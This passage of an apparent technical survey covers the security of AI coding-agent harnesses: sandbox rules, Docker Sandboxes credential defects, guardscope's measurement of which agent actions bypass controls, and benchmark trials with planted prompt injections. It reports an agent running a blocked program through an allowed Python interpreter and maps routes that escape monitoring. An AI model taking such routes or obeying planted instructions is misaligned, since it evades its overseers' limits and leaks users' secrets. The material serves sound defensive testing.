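NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* has a rule that covers both defects. It comes from the company's AI red team, a group that looks for weaknesses by attacking systems. The team treats three controls as mandatory:

- Block network access except to known destinations.
- Block file writes outside the workspace, which is the folder the agent works in.
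- Block writes to configuration files wherever they are, including inside the workspace.

The third control is unusually strict. A user may approve some other writes outside the workspace, but the red team wants no approval option for the agent's configuration files, so that only the user can edit them, by hand.

This strictness makes sense because one write to a configuration file can affect many later actions. Such files can define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain events, or start tool servers, which are programs that give the agent more tools. According to NVIDIA, both often run outside the sandbox. A project's settings can also list the allowed and forbidden commands. If a bad hook is saved in a shared repository, it can affect everyone who copies the repository. An approval prompt is weak protection against such changes, particularly if users approve as carelessly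 as the testers in Anthropic's study.

Under this rule, an agent can no longer set up a project's hooks or add a tool server by itself, but it can still write out the proposed settings for the user to copy into the file. The extra work seems worth it because these files change much less often than source code.

Deciding which files the rule should cover is harder. stack.watch describes a defect in Docker Sandboxes, versions 0.31.0 up to but not including 0.50.0, in which Git ran on the host and used configuration stored in the project's repository. If the sandbox had write access to that repository, code inside it could influence Git on the host. A list of the agent's own settings files would have missed this configuration because it belonged to Git. A tester can build a better list by recording which project files are read by programs outside the sandbox, then check that the agent cannot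 write to any that affect those programs.

The rule does not cover the Codex defect, because the boundary came from an argument in the model's output and the agent did not have to edit any file. A broader rule would forbid any value the agent controls from defining its limits, whether that value is in a file, an argument or an environment variable.

### Docker Sandboxes: an approval that a kit update could stretch

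Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs. A proxy on the host adds the real credentials to outgoing requests, much as OpenShell's supervisor does, so the agent never holds them. Developers can add kits, which are packages that configure an agent and the services it uses. When a developer approves a kit, Docker records which domains may receive each credential.

A defect in this arrangement, CVE-2026-136998, affected versions from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. According to IT之家's news report *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, later runs checked only whether the developer had approved the service, such as OpenAI, and no longer checked the destination. An update to the kit could therefore send a credential to a new address without a new approval.

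Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at Endor Labs, found the defect. PCQuest reports that it affected 13 services that shared the same code, and that the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. The attack did not require escaping the virtual machine, so in the terms used for KAIROS, authorization failed while confinement held. NVIDIA's rule would not have prevented this, because whoever updated the kit made the change and the agent did not need to write anything.

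#### Did version 0.43.0 remove an earlier guarantee?

The reported range of affected versions starts at 0.43.0, where the faulty code first appeared. That release may have removed a working check, which would be a TCB regression, or added a feature without one.

Older release notes point to a regression. Credentials in kits predate 0.43.0, since Docker introduced a new kit format with its own credential structure in version 0.38.0, in August 2026. An even older note, preserved in NewReleases' *docker/sbx-releases v0.33.0-rc3*, describes the setting `credentials.failClosed`, which made Docker drop any credential whose destination the user had not approved before it created the sandbox.

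At least some users therefore had a check on destinations before 0.43.0, and they probably lost it. But the note only describes a check made when someone creates a sandbox, so Docker may not have repeated it after a kit changed. A tester could find out by approving a kit, changing its destination and running it again, both on 0.43.0 and on the last release before it. If only 0.43.0 sends the credential to the new destination, that release introduced a regression. If both releases do, the fault predates the reported range.

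#### The repair and its test

Version 0.55.0 restricts kits to the approved destinations, with separate lists for API keys and for OAuth, which gives programs access through tokens instead of passwords. Docker treats a credential with no approved destination as missing, so the check fails closed. Docker had already made a similar change for custom secrets in 0.51.0, which stopped substituting credentials if the user had not named a destination. The release notes list the 0.51.0 change as breaking because users had to repair their old settings.

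A developer can check that the defect has not returned by approving a kit for one test server, switching the kit to a second server, and confirming that the second server never receives the dummy credential. The test should cover API keys and OAuth.

According to IT之家, Docker's policy log recorded an ordinary allowed connection and did not show that the proxy had added a credential. A test that used this log as its oracle (the basis for deciding whether the test passed) could miss the leak, so the second server has to record what it receives.

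Limits can also disappear after a restart. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), Docker Sandboxes from version 0.14.0 up to but not including 0.33.0 blocked ICMP, the protocol behind the ping command, when it first created a network but not when it rebuilt the network after a restart. In a later defect, which Docker fixed in 0.53.0, a network port that the user had closed could reopen after a restart. Tests should therefore check a limit again after each event that rebuilds or reloads it, including restarts and kit updates.

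### Checking one action and running another

An agent can also get past a limit without changing it if what the enforcement layer checks differs from what the computer then does. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) identifies this pattern in a review of five advisories published between 13 and 16 October 2026. The table lists the properties that should have held.

| Product | Property that failed | Affected versions | Repair |
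|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | The check interprets a command as the shell will run it | Before 2.25.4 | 2.25.4 |
| Roo Code | The check interprets a command as the shell will run it | All, up to 3.54.0 | None |
| Claude Agent SDK for Python | A session identifier cannot act as a command-line option | Before 0.2.121 | 0.2.121 |
| JetBrains Junie CLI | An untrusted project cannot run code through its tool-server settings | Before 26.8.3 | 26.8.3 |
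| Z.ai ZCode | A project's tool servers start only after the user agrees | 3.11.2.6792 | Unclear |

Roo Code's developers archived the project in May 2026, so its users need to move to another tool.

The pattern is clearest in Mistral Vibe and Roo Code. Both compare commands with a list of what the agent may run, but the program that made the comparison and the shell that ran the command could interpret the same text differently. Let *x* be the text of a command, *c*(*x*) the action the check believes it describes, *e*(*x*) the action the shell performs, and *A* the set of allowed actions. The check is sound only if, for every *x*,

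*c*(*x*) ∈ *A* implies *e*(*x*) ∈ *A*.

Even a perfect list of allowed actions cannot make up for a wrong *c*. In a related defect, the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, passed a session identifier to another program without checking it, and that program could treat the identifier as an instruction. The defect mattered only in applications that accepted identifiers from outsiders.

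The same mismatch can affect addresses and files. According to stack.watch, one part of Docker Sandboxes treated hostnames as case-sensitive when deciding whether to hide credentials in a reply, but the part that routed the request did not. In another defect, Docker checked a path and then connected using the same name, which could point somewhere else by then.

A developer can close such gaps by interpreting the input once and passing the result to both the check and the program that acts on it. Docker did something similar in 0.53.0 for kits that supply an installation command as a list of arguments. Each argument now goes to the program literally, with no shell to reinterpret it. If a product must accept shell text, the check should refuse anything it cannot interpret with certainty.

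A developer can test the check by generating many commands, running them in a disposable environment and recording which programs start. Sistla and colleagues tested Tether's translation in a similar way. If the check failed to identify a program that started, the check has a fault, even if the policy would have allowed that program.

Regression tests need to cover more than the reported input, as two defects in Amazon's AgentCore show. A function in AgentCore's Python toolkit installs software packages, and a package name passed to it could run as a command. Amazon first repaired this in version 1.6.1 by replacing a list of forbidden characters with a stricter rule. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, the security company BeyondTrust then found a different kind of package name that could get past the new rule. Amazon made a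 second repair in version 1.18.1. A test of the property "no package name starts another command" had a better chance of finding the remaining fault than a test built from the original report, which could have passed after the first repair.

A change in how the enforcement layer interprets input can also alter what existing rules allow. Since version 0.53.0, Docker Sandboxes has ignored capitalization when it compares web paths with its rules, and Docker advises users to review any rule that depends on capitalization. Rules that allow paths now match more spellings, as do rules that forbid them. If a server treats two spellings as different pages, the update could let the agent reach a page that the old version blocked.

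Junie CLI and ZCode fit the pattern less well because, as Cornelißen notes, they had no approval step to bypass. The settings came with the project, so making them read-only to the agent would not have helped. The products needed to get the user's approval before applying them. Claude Code asks for this approval in interactive sessions, but according to the documentation that Cornelißen cites, it loads a project's tool servers without asking in non-interactive mode. A company that uses it to check code from strangers should run the test in that mode too, with an unapproved tool server in the project, and confirm that the server does not start.

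## guardscope: measuring which actions a control checks

Junie CLI and ZCode let a tool server start without approval. The start never reached a check, so better rules would not have helped users. This was a failure of complete mediation. Developers usually point to a system's design as evidence that it has this property, but Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measure it in *guardscope*. They list the routes by which an agent can cause an effect, replay a fixed set of actions through a working deployment, and use a sensor in the operating system kernel to find out which actions took effect without a check.

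The result depends on the list of paths. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a kernel-level checkpoint for agents' tool calls. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the checkpoint covered all 123 paths. The developer withdrew the claim after a new count showed 59 paths, only 43 of which were checked.

### Fifteen routes to an effect

Toyoda and colleagues derived 15 action paths from the ways real harnesses carry out actions. The paths fall into seven families if all calls to tool servers count as one.

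| Family | Paths |
|---|---|
| Inside the harness | A tool that changes only the harness's memory; a built-in tool that works on files or the network directly |
| Started programs | A program that ends with the tool call; a background program that keeps running after it |
| Network | A direct connection; a connection through a helper program on the same machine |
| Tool servers | A call over HTTP; a call through a local program's input and output pipes; a call over another local channel; a call made from inside another tool |
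| Delegation | A task given to a subagent |
| Deferred execution | A job handed to a scheduler or another system service |
| Outside tool calls | Model output that the harness acts on without a tool call; a request to a tool server that is not a tool call; a request from a tool server back to the harness |

Some of these paths look alike but give a control different chances to check the agent's actions. Suppose a coding agent asks to run a program. If the program finishes before the tool call returns, the check on the call covers what it does. If it keeps running in the background, as a development server does, its later actions get no new check. If the agent hands the program to the system's scheduler, it starts later as a child of the scheduler, with no visible connection to the harness.

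The researchers developed the list in discussion with two AI models, and nothing proves that it is complete. A control that checks all 15 paths may still lack complete mediation, because the list may omit some paths.

### Eight places for a control

guardscope describes eight deployments, which differ in where the control is and what the network allows:

- no control at all;
- a gateway, here a proxy between the harness and its tool servers, that checks tool calls over HTTP;
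- the same gateway with a network filter that blocks other outbound connections;
- the gateway and filter, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway;
- the harness's own permission system;
- the harness's permission system together with a gateway;
- a policy engine inside the harness process, which checks each tool call as the harness sends it to the tool;
- a control in the operating system kernel.

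KAIROS's monitor, at the edge of a virtual machine, does not fit any of these exactly.

An action counts as checked if its route crosses an enforcement point. It counts as bypassed if it crosses none and nothing else stops it. It counts as prevented if a mechanism outside the policy, such as the network filter, blocks it. Toyoda and colleagues worked out the expected result for each path in each deployment. In the table, "Depends" means the result varies with how a company connects the parts. The three deployments with a control inside the harness have the same results and share a column. In the deployment with no control, every action counts as bypassed.

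| Path | Gateway | Gateway and filter | All tool servers through gateway | Inside the harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool call over pipes or another local channel (2 paths) | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Program that ends with the call | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
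| Tool that changes only memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Prevented | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
| Direct operation by a built-in tool, local helper, background program, request from a tool server (4 paths) | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Job for a scheduler | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
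| Tool-server call inside another tool, request that is not a tool call (2 paths) | Depends | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Subagent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Model output without a tool call | Bypassed | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |

A plain gateway checks one path for certain, a harness's permission system checks five, and a control in the kernel checks 13. Five paths cross no enforcement point outside the kernel, so a company can't cover them by adding a gateway to its harness permissions. These paths are direct operations by built-in tools, local helpers, scheduled jobs, background programs and requests from tool servers. In the researchers' survey of existing products, gateways are the largest group, and only one product enforces rules in the kernel.

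Some entries in the matrix are questionable. It lists direct operations as unchecked by harness permissions and gives Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files as the example, but Claude Code applies permission rules to edits. The entry makes sense only if "checked" refers to the file operation itself rather than the request that led to it. If the request counted, harness permissions would check six paths. The matrix also seems to contain an error for the deployment that combines harness permissions with a gateway. It lists a call made inside another tool as bypassed, but that call might go through the gateway, just as it might when the gateway is the only control.

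### How a run works

guardscope first predicts a control's coverage from its source code. For each path, the analysis asks what the control would have to intercept and looks for code that does so. It then tests the prediction on a running system.

This pairing has a precedent in work on the Linux kernel. Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards (2002), in *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, examined 216 hooks, which are points where the kernel calls a security module to decide whether to allow an operation. They worried that a later kernel change could leave a sensitive operation reachable without its check, which would be a TCB regression. Their runtime tool found five anomalies, and developers fixed four of them as bugs. Source code analysis then found another exploitable fault, in which the kernel checked one file but could then use a different one. Both methods are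 useful because source analysis covers paths that no test exercises and running the system shows what the deployed version does.

A guardscope run has four steps:

1. The framework builds the deployment and loads the policy.
2. It submits one action that the policy must refuse. The run continues only if the control refuses the action and records the refusal.
3. The harness carries out 15 prepared actions with no model running.
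4. The framework compares the control's records with those of the kernel sensor.

The second step exists because a control can be running before it enforces anything. If measurement began too early, actions would appear to bypass a control that was still loading its policy. HOL's *Non-coverage contract*, a list of agent actions that the company's guard for coding agents does not check, contains a similar idea. HOL reports its protection for the agent Cline in JetBrains editors as unverified until it has observed a live refusal. HOL wrote the list itself, and a guardscope run could test such claims.

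Replaying actions without a model makes every run the same and costs little. It also tests forbidden actions that a well-behaved agent would never attempt. However, a replay doesn't show which routes a real model would choose.

#### The kernel sensor as test oracle

The sensor is Tracee, an open-source program that uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. guardscope uses the sensor's record as the test oracle and checks the control's own records against it, because a product's own log can miss a leak, as the Docker Sandboxes log did. The test framework starts the sensor, and no component under test can choose or alter it.

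| Control's record | Sensor's record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | The action took effect | Checked and allowed |
| Refused | No trace of the action | Checked and refused |
| Refused | The action took effect | A failed refusal, which guardscope reports |
| None | The action took effect | Bypassed |
| None | Another mechanism blocked the action | Prevented |

guardscope marks an action as indeterminate if the records cannot settle what happened. The third row would expose an agent framework that logs a refusal and then runs the call anyway, a fault that Agenra's proofs could not rule out.

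To match the two records, guardscope puts an identifier in each tool call, and the control must copy that identifier into its log. The control never receives the identifiers in advance, so guardscope can detect an invented record. An action that crosses no enforcement point leaves no such record, so guardscope identifies it by its target, such as a file or address that the test reserves for that action.

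A kernel sensor also depends on other software being trustworthy. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes another eBPF monitor for agents, which relies on the kernel, the eBPF system and the privileged program that loads the monitor. If the control under test also runs in the kernel, one kernel fault could give false information to both the control and the sensor.

Kernel updates are a more ordinary risk. Slides from Isovalent, which develops eBPF-based monitoring software, list ways a new kernel release can break a monitor that attaches to internal kernel functions. The monitor may attach to nothing if a function has disappeared, or read the wrong data if the function's arguments have changed. guardscope requires a health report from the sensor in every run and labels results without the sensor as unverified. The health report might still miss a sensor that runs normally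 but reads the wrong data, so after a kernel update a tester should first confirm that the sensor records a few known actions correctly.

### What the runs found

Seven of the 15 actions are tool calls. The other eight are file writes, program starts, attempts to read credentials and direct network traffic. Together, the actions cover four of the 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls over pipes, direct operations and direct network connections.

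| Deployment | Control tested | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Microsoft's agent governance toolkit | HTTP tool calls only | 0 | All others |
| Gateway and filter | The same | HTTP tool calls only | 2 | All others |
| All tool servers through gateway | The same | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Harness permissions | Those of the harness Pi | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Harness permissions and gateway | Both of the above | 7 | 0 | 8 |
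| Policy engine in the harness | Pi's engine | 7, one of them refused | 0 | 8 |
| Kernel | ActPlane | 7, one of them refused | 0 | 8 |

Outside the kernel, the results match the derived matrix for the four paths. The plain gateway gave the same counts with a second harness, OpenClaw, which suggests that the result comes from the gateway's position rather than from anything specific to Pi.

The two prevented actions were direct network connections, which the filter blocked. The gateway does not record such connections, whether they succeed or fail. If a later release dropped the filter, both actions would change from prevented to bypassed, but the gateway's log would not change. Like KAIROS's firewall rule, the filter is part of the trusted computing base, and only an independent observer would detect its removal.

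#### The gap at the kernel

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the control that guardscope tested in the kernel. The control allowed six actions, refused one and missed eight. It refused a program start by killing the program. It missed all seven tool calls and one message sent by UDP, a network protocol that can send data without first opening a connection.

According to the derived matrix, a control in the kernel should have seen all 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues still count this run as a confirmation because they treat the kernel column as an upper limit on what a control in that position could check. That is a fair use of the column, but the figure of 13 paths then does not predict the coverage of any actual product. The measured result is a better guide for an operator choosing a kernel control.

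ActPlane's guarantee is narrower than the matrix. Zheng and colleagues promise only that "every event delivered to a configured hook is checked", and the hooks cover events such as program starts, file operations and new connections. An action that triggers none of them can take effect unchecked without violating the guarantee. Zheng and colleagues found similar gaps in their safety tests, where some agents caused the forbidden effect inside a service that the hooks did not reach.

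The run also depended on the kernel version, since ActPlane failed to load on two others that the researchers tried. On the version that worked, it ran in a mode that uses tracepoints, fixed observation points in the kernel. In ActPlane's design, tracepoints allow it to kill a program after an operation, but refusing an operation beforehand requires the security hooks that Jaeger and colleagues studied. A routine system update could therefore remove or weaken such a control without any change to its code or policy. The refusal check at the start of a run would catch a control that failed to load.

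#### Two equal scores with nothing in common

Of the 15 actions, the controls inside the harness checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane, the control in the kernel, checked seven of the other eight. Together they would have checked 14 and missed only the UDP message, assuming that they do not interfere with each other. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls from different layers in this way, but they did not run this combination.

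A coverage percentage can therefore hide a regression, just as the overall miss rate hid new misses by Claude Code's classifier. A release could lose the check on every tool call, gain checks on file writes and program starts, and keep the same score.

The runs did not test most of the matrix. The entries for eleven paths, including every entry marked "Depends", are based only on analysis. Of the five paths that no control outside the kernel checks, the runs tested only one, direct operations. The entry for programs that end with a tool call is also untested. The workload does start programs, but the harness starts them as direct operations, so the harness controls missed them.

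### Coverage and meaning

A control in the kernel covers the most paths but, like OpenShell's proxy, lacks much of the context that the harness has. It can detect that a process opened a file and identify the parent process, but not the tool or session that caused this. It also detects activity from unrelated programs on the same computer.

The harness has the better view of only some actions, however. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares what a check on tool calls and a sandbox can each observe. For a web request, the check can read the message, while the sandbox sees only the network destination. For a file read, the check has only the path that the model wrote, while the sandbox has the file that the path leads to. A rule about message content therefore fits the harness, and a rule about which file a program may open fits the kernel.

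To evaluate ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues replayed 190 recorded sequences of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three controls that checked only tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. The difference came mainly from violations inside scripts. The other three controls detected almost none of the violations in which a harmless-looking command concealed the forbidden action.

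But someone first has to express each rule in terms the kernel can recognize. A kernel control can't enforce "Run the tests before committing" without the exact test command. Zheng and colleagues studied instruction files from 64 software projects and found that 73.6% of the rules whose violations a computer could observe needed such details from the project or the current task. A language model wrote the kernel rules for the test, and 17 of ActPlane's 18 false alarms came from rules that were too broad.

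#### Connecting an event to the request behind it

Other researchers try to recover the missing meaning by linking kernel events to the model's messages. *AgentSight* (2025) records both and matches them afterwards by process tree, timing and arguments. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this fails for deferred work. Suppose an agent adds a job to the system's scheduler and exits. The scheduler runs the job an hour later, outside the agent's process tree and long after the model's message. Whether the job was legitimate depends on what the user had asked for, which can't be determined from the later event.

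AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model. The kernel monitor attaches the label to the processes that follow from the exchange and to the files they write, and any process that later opens one of those files receives the label too. In two case studies, one with a scheduled job and one with a poisoned instruction file, the labels led back to the original exchange. The monitor added at most 8% to the running time of three test tasks. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often a label reaches an unrelated process or misses a related one. A tester could therefore use the labels to investigate an event but shouldn't yet rely on them for a verdict.

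### A checked action can still be the wrong one to allow

guardscope measures whether an action's route crosses an enforcement point. It does not measure whether the control then makes the right decision, as Toyoda and colleagues acknowledge. A gateway that approved every request would get full marks for the tool calls that pass through it, provided it refused the one action at the start.

Singh and Srinivasa tested an agent that has to upload a status report to an approved service. Its sandbox has no network access, so a program on the host sends the requests that a guard has approved. In some runs, text planted in the project tells the agent to include a secret in the upload. The guard checks each request, but its rule covers only the destination, so it approves the request and the host program sends the secret.

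In Singh and Srinivasa's two main experiments, with 110 and 300 runs, no attack caused harm when the sandbox was used alone, but the agent completed only half to three quarters of the ordinary tasks because it could not upload anything. Adding the host program made uploads work again, but secrets leaked. They then added a check that refused any message containing a complete line from a sensitive file. All the ordinary tasks still succeeded, but two attacks got past the check because the message contained only the secret value and not the whole line. Guardscope would still count every one of these uploads as checked.

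A stricter rule accepted only the exact text that the company had agreed to publish. It stopped both attacks in a test of 12 runs, but it also refused two harmless reports that differed from that text only in formatting. In a follow-up of four runs, a version that ignored formatting differences accepted the harmless reports and still stopped the attacks. All these experiments used a single model and tasks that the researchers wrote, so they show how a destination rule can fail but not how often it would.

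The test oracle had the same weakness as the guard. Singh and Srinivasa judged each run by what the receiving server got, independently of the guard's log, but in a separate set of 72 runs their detector missed three disclosures because the secret arrived in a form it did not recognize. guardscope's kernel sensor could not have found them either, because it records connections but not what was sent.

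## HarnessSecurity-Bench: what security settings do in six coding agents

guardscope measures which actions reach a control. An operator choosing settings also needs to know how much harm each setting prevents and how much useful work it blocks. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, measured both for coding agents. They first surveyed ten security mechanisms in 40 harnesses. They then ran 2,500 trials in six of them (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, gptme and Qwen Code), switching one mechanism on or off at a time wherever the product allowed it.

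### Ten mechanisms in 40 harnesses

| Mechanism | What it does when it is on |
|---|---|
| Auto-approval | Skips some or all requests for confirmation |
| Network isolation | Blocks outbound connections, sometimes with a list of exceptions |
| Command allowlist | Runs listed commands, and refuses or asks about the rest |
| Command denylist | Blocks listed commands |
| Tool-server permissions | Limits which tool servers and tools the agent may use |
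| Injection filter | Marks, detects or removes instructions in untrusted content |
| Path restriction | Limits which files the agent may read or write |
| Read-only mode | Prevents lasting changes |
| Project trust | Limits what an untrusted project's own settings, instructions and programs can do |
| Audit log | Records actions and decisions |

Three language models and two researchers independently rated all 400 pairs of harness and mechanism, using documentation and any available source code. A rating needed three of the five votes, and researchers settled the 18 pairs without a majority. The models had to cite the lines that supported each rating. If the documentation did not mention a mechanism, that alone did not count as evidence that it was absent.

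| Rating | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Present and always on | 32 |
| Present and on by default, but the user can turn it off | 64 |
| Present, but off until the user enables it | 109 |
| Absent | 83 |
| Unresolved | 112 |

The survey therefore confirmed a mechanism in 205 pairs, and in just over half of those it was off by default. Excluding auto-approval, which is safer off, the share was still close to half (83 of 175). Some of these defaults make sense. Read-only mode was off in 30 of the 31 harnesses that had it, since a coding agent can't edit code in that mode. Network isolation is a more serious gap, and only Codex CLI had it on by default among the six harnesses in the trials.

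Pairs went unresolved mostly because vendors did not disclose enough information. Unresolved pairs make up 53% of the pairs for closed-source products and 16% for open-source ones. For all 13 closed-source products, the raters could not establish whether an injection filter existed or was on by default.

### The effective configuration as part of the base

When half of the available protections are off by default, a company can't tell from a product's name and version what it enforces. Two developers can run the same release of the same agent, one with its network blocked and the other with full access. In coding agents, the administrators' settings mentioned in the Department of Defense definition often determine whether a mechanism runs at all, so the effective configuration is part of the trusted computing base.

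That configuration can be hard to determine. According to Anthropic, Claude Code combines four settings files with any managed settings that the user's organization sends from a central console. Managed settings override the others, except in a few security-sensitive cases where a stricter value from a lower level still applies (Anthropic, *Deploy managed settings*). An administrator who reads only one file may therefore be wrong about which settings are in effect. The code that combines the sources is also part of the trusted computing base, because a release that changed their order of precedence could remove a restriction without changing any file.

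A tester should check from the user's side that a setting works. For example, Anthropic lets administrators disable the mode in which Claude Code skips permission prompts, including prompts for writes to its own protected settings folder. To test this, the tester can try to turn on that mode on a developer's machine and confirm that it stays off. Zhu and colleagues want products to display the security settings in effect, which would make such checks easier.

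### Switching one setting at a time

All trials ran on the language model GLM-5.2 and used 23 coding tasks in six programming languages. Each task combined a legitimate user instruction with an environment containing a planted attack. The attack usually presented an unauthorized action as a normal part of the job, but every task could be completed without taking that action.

In one task, the agent has to repair a program that retries failed jobs. The project's maintenance and release notes contain instructions to empty a queue, upload a build token and delete recovery snapshots. Nine checks cover the requested work, and five look for the effects the attacker wanted.

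These two sets of checks are separate test oracles. Both apply fixed rules to files, databases, execution events and the records of receiving servers, and the agent cannot access either set of checks. Zhu and colleagues did not rely on the agent's own account or on a language model's judgement, because an agent can refuse in words and still make the forbidden call.

For each comparison, the researchers kept the task, attack, model and other security settings the same and switched only the mechanism under test. They ran every combination of task, harness and setting ten times. If *A* is the share of attack checks that found the attacker's effect and *U* is the share of utility checks that passed, the measured changes are

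Δ*A* = *A*(on) − *A*(off) and Δ*U* = *U*(on) − *U*(off).

These are shares of checks, not of runs, so tasks with more checks count for more. The job-retry task supplies 50 of the 60 attack checks for each harness in the auto-approval test, and a second task supplies the other ten. Checks from the same run also tend to succeed or fail together, so 60 checks provide less evidence than 60 independent runs.

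The researchers could not compare some mechanisms because a product lacked them or had no way to turn them off. They left out audit logs, which record actions but do not prevent them.

### What each setting prevented and what it cost

The table includes only harnesses that the researchers tested with the mechanism both on and off.

| Mechanism | Harnesses | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Utility, off | Utility, on |
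|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approval | 6 | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Tool-server permissions | 6 | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
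| Project trust | 5 | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| Injection filter | 1 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

The "off" figures differ so much because each mechanism has its own tasks and attacks. The denylist's 41.7% averages one task in which 83.3% of the attack checks succeeded and another in which none did. With read-only mode off, the attacks rarely worked, so the fall from 8.3% to 0.8% is a change from ten successful checks to one. Readers can't use the table to rank the mechanisms, because a mechanism with easier attacks to stop would look better.

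#### Auto-approval

With auto-approval off, a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the harness's permission requests. In Codex CLI, 81.7% of attack checks still succeeded. None succeeded in Qwen Code, but the agent passed only half of the utility checks there. The 29.2% average therefore depends on the reviewing model and on how each harness used it.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that human reviewers tire, and that safety was highest when a guard sent them only some of the agent's actions to review.

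Turning on auto-approval raised attack success in every harness but did not always improve utility, which rose by 2.3 percentage points in Gemini CLI and fell by 0.8 points in Claude Code. In those two products, the main benefit would be fewer interruptions for the user.

#### Network isolation and read-only mode

Network isolation stopped nearly every attack in its test but lowered utility by 24.5 points, almost entirely on work that needed the network. In one task, the agent has to install packages from an online registry, and the installation also triggers a hidden request that sends data to the attacker. With isolation on, Claude Code could not reach the registry, so neither the installation nor the hidden request went through. Attack success fell from 100% to zero, and utility fell from 96% to 76%.

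The setting blocked the attack by blocking the installation. An operator could allow access only to the registry, but would then have to test whether the hidden request still failed. The sandbox without network access that Singh and Srinivasa tested had a similar drawback.

Read-only mode lowered utility by 34.0 points, but this figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In the Takeaway Ordering task, the share of utility checks passed fell from 82.3% to 24.5%, while in Bike Dispatch Audit it fell only from 54.2% to 50.0%. Zhu and colleagues trace nearly all of the overall loss to checks that required lasting changes to the code. Read-only mode is therefore a poor choice for writing software, but it may reduce utility only slightly when the agent just has to inspect software.

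#### Allowlists and denylists

The command allowlist cut attack success from 98.1% to 50.0% and lowered utility by only 1.5 points. The utility figure does not include token use, which rose from 35.0 million input tokens with the allowlist off to 79.4 million with it on. Most of the increase was in Claude Code. Zhu and colleagues do not explain it, but agents may have used the extra tokens looking for other ways to do what the allowlist blocked.

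The denylist reduced attack success by 40.4 points and raised utility by 5.2 points. Utility rose because some attacks had damaged the requested work. In one task, the planted text led agents to copy a signing key. The key ended up in the report they had to deliver and made it invalid. The denylist blocked the copy, so the report stayed valid.

A denylist stops only the commands on it, so attacks that use other commands could succeed more often. In gptme, which has a denylist that users can't turn off, 40% of the attack checks still succeeded, about the same as in the other harnesses with their denylists off. A mechanism can therefore get the survey's highest rating and still provide little protection.

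#### Averages that hide the outcome

No harness had an attack success rate close to the 46.9% average for path restriction. The setting reduced attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme. In Claude Code it stayed at 97.5%, and in Qwen Code it fell only from 92.5% to 90%. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The attacks used helper programs to write or delete files outside the permitted folders, so one possible reason is that some restrictions covered the agent's file tools but not the programs it started. Codex's restriction is a sandbox that also applies to those programs.

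The effect of tool-server permissions also varied by task. In two of the three tasks, the attack needed a privileged tool or update that the user's request did not require, and the setting reduced attack success from 83.3% to 8.3%. In the third, attackers planted business records to make the agent delete evidence and change access rights. Some of the remaining tools could still alter the protected data, and attack success fell only from 81.7% to 77.1%. A list of permitted tools can't prevent harm through a tool that the task needs, so the policy also has to limit what the agent does with that tool.

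All of the utility loss for project trust came from Gemini CLI, which failed closed by refusing to start in an untrusted folder. The other four harnesses completed all the requested work, and attack success against them fell from 75.8% to 50.4%. For the injection filter, the difference was two attack checks out of 60, too few to show that the filter had any effect.

### A forbidden program that ran by another route

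In one allowlist task, the planted material told the agent to run a checking program that was not on the list. Qwen Code blocked the agent from running it directly, but after finishing the legitimate tests, the agent ran it through a Python interpreter that the list allowed. The run passed all six utility checks, and all three attack checks found the attacker's effect. In another run with the same setting, the agent completed the task without running the program, so the task did not require it.

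An allowlist that contains an interpreter indirectly permits every program the interpreter can start. A test therefore has to check whether the protected operation took place, because refusing one command doesn't show that other routes are blocked. A developer can create a program outside the list that only leaves a record when it runs. The test should try to start this program directly and through each allowed command, then look for the record. It should also confirm that the legitimate task still works. If the company needs the interpreter, it has to limit the interpreter's effects with a sandbox.

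Adding an interpreter to an existing allowlist can cause a TCB regression in this way. The harness still blocks the direct command, so a test that tries only that command will pass. Zhu and colleagues recommend retesting alternative routes after any change to permissions or to how a harness directs tool calls.

That run counts as a full success for both the user and the attacker, an overlap that is hidden when utility and attack success are reported as separate averages. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) adds a "Safe-Useful Rate", the share of runs in which the agent completes the task and the attack fails. When users asked agents to run a project's tests, the agents completed the task in 68.7% of runs, but only 34.9% of runs were both safe and useful.

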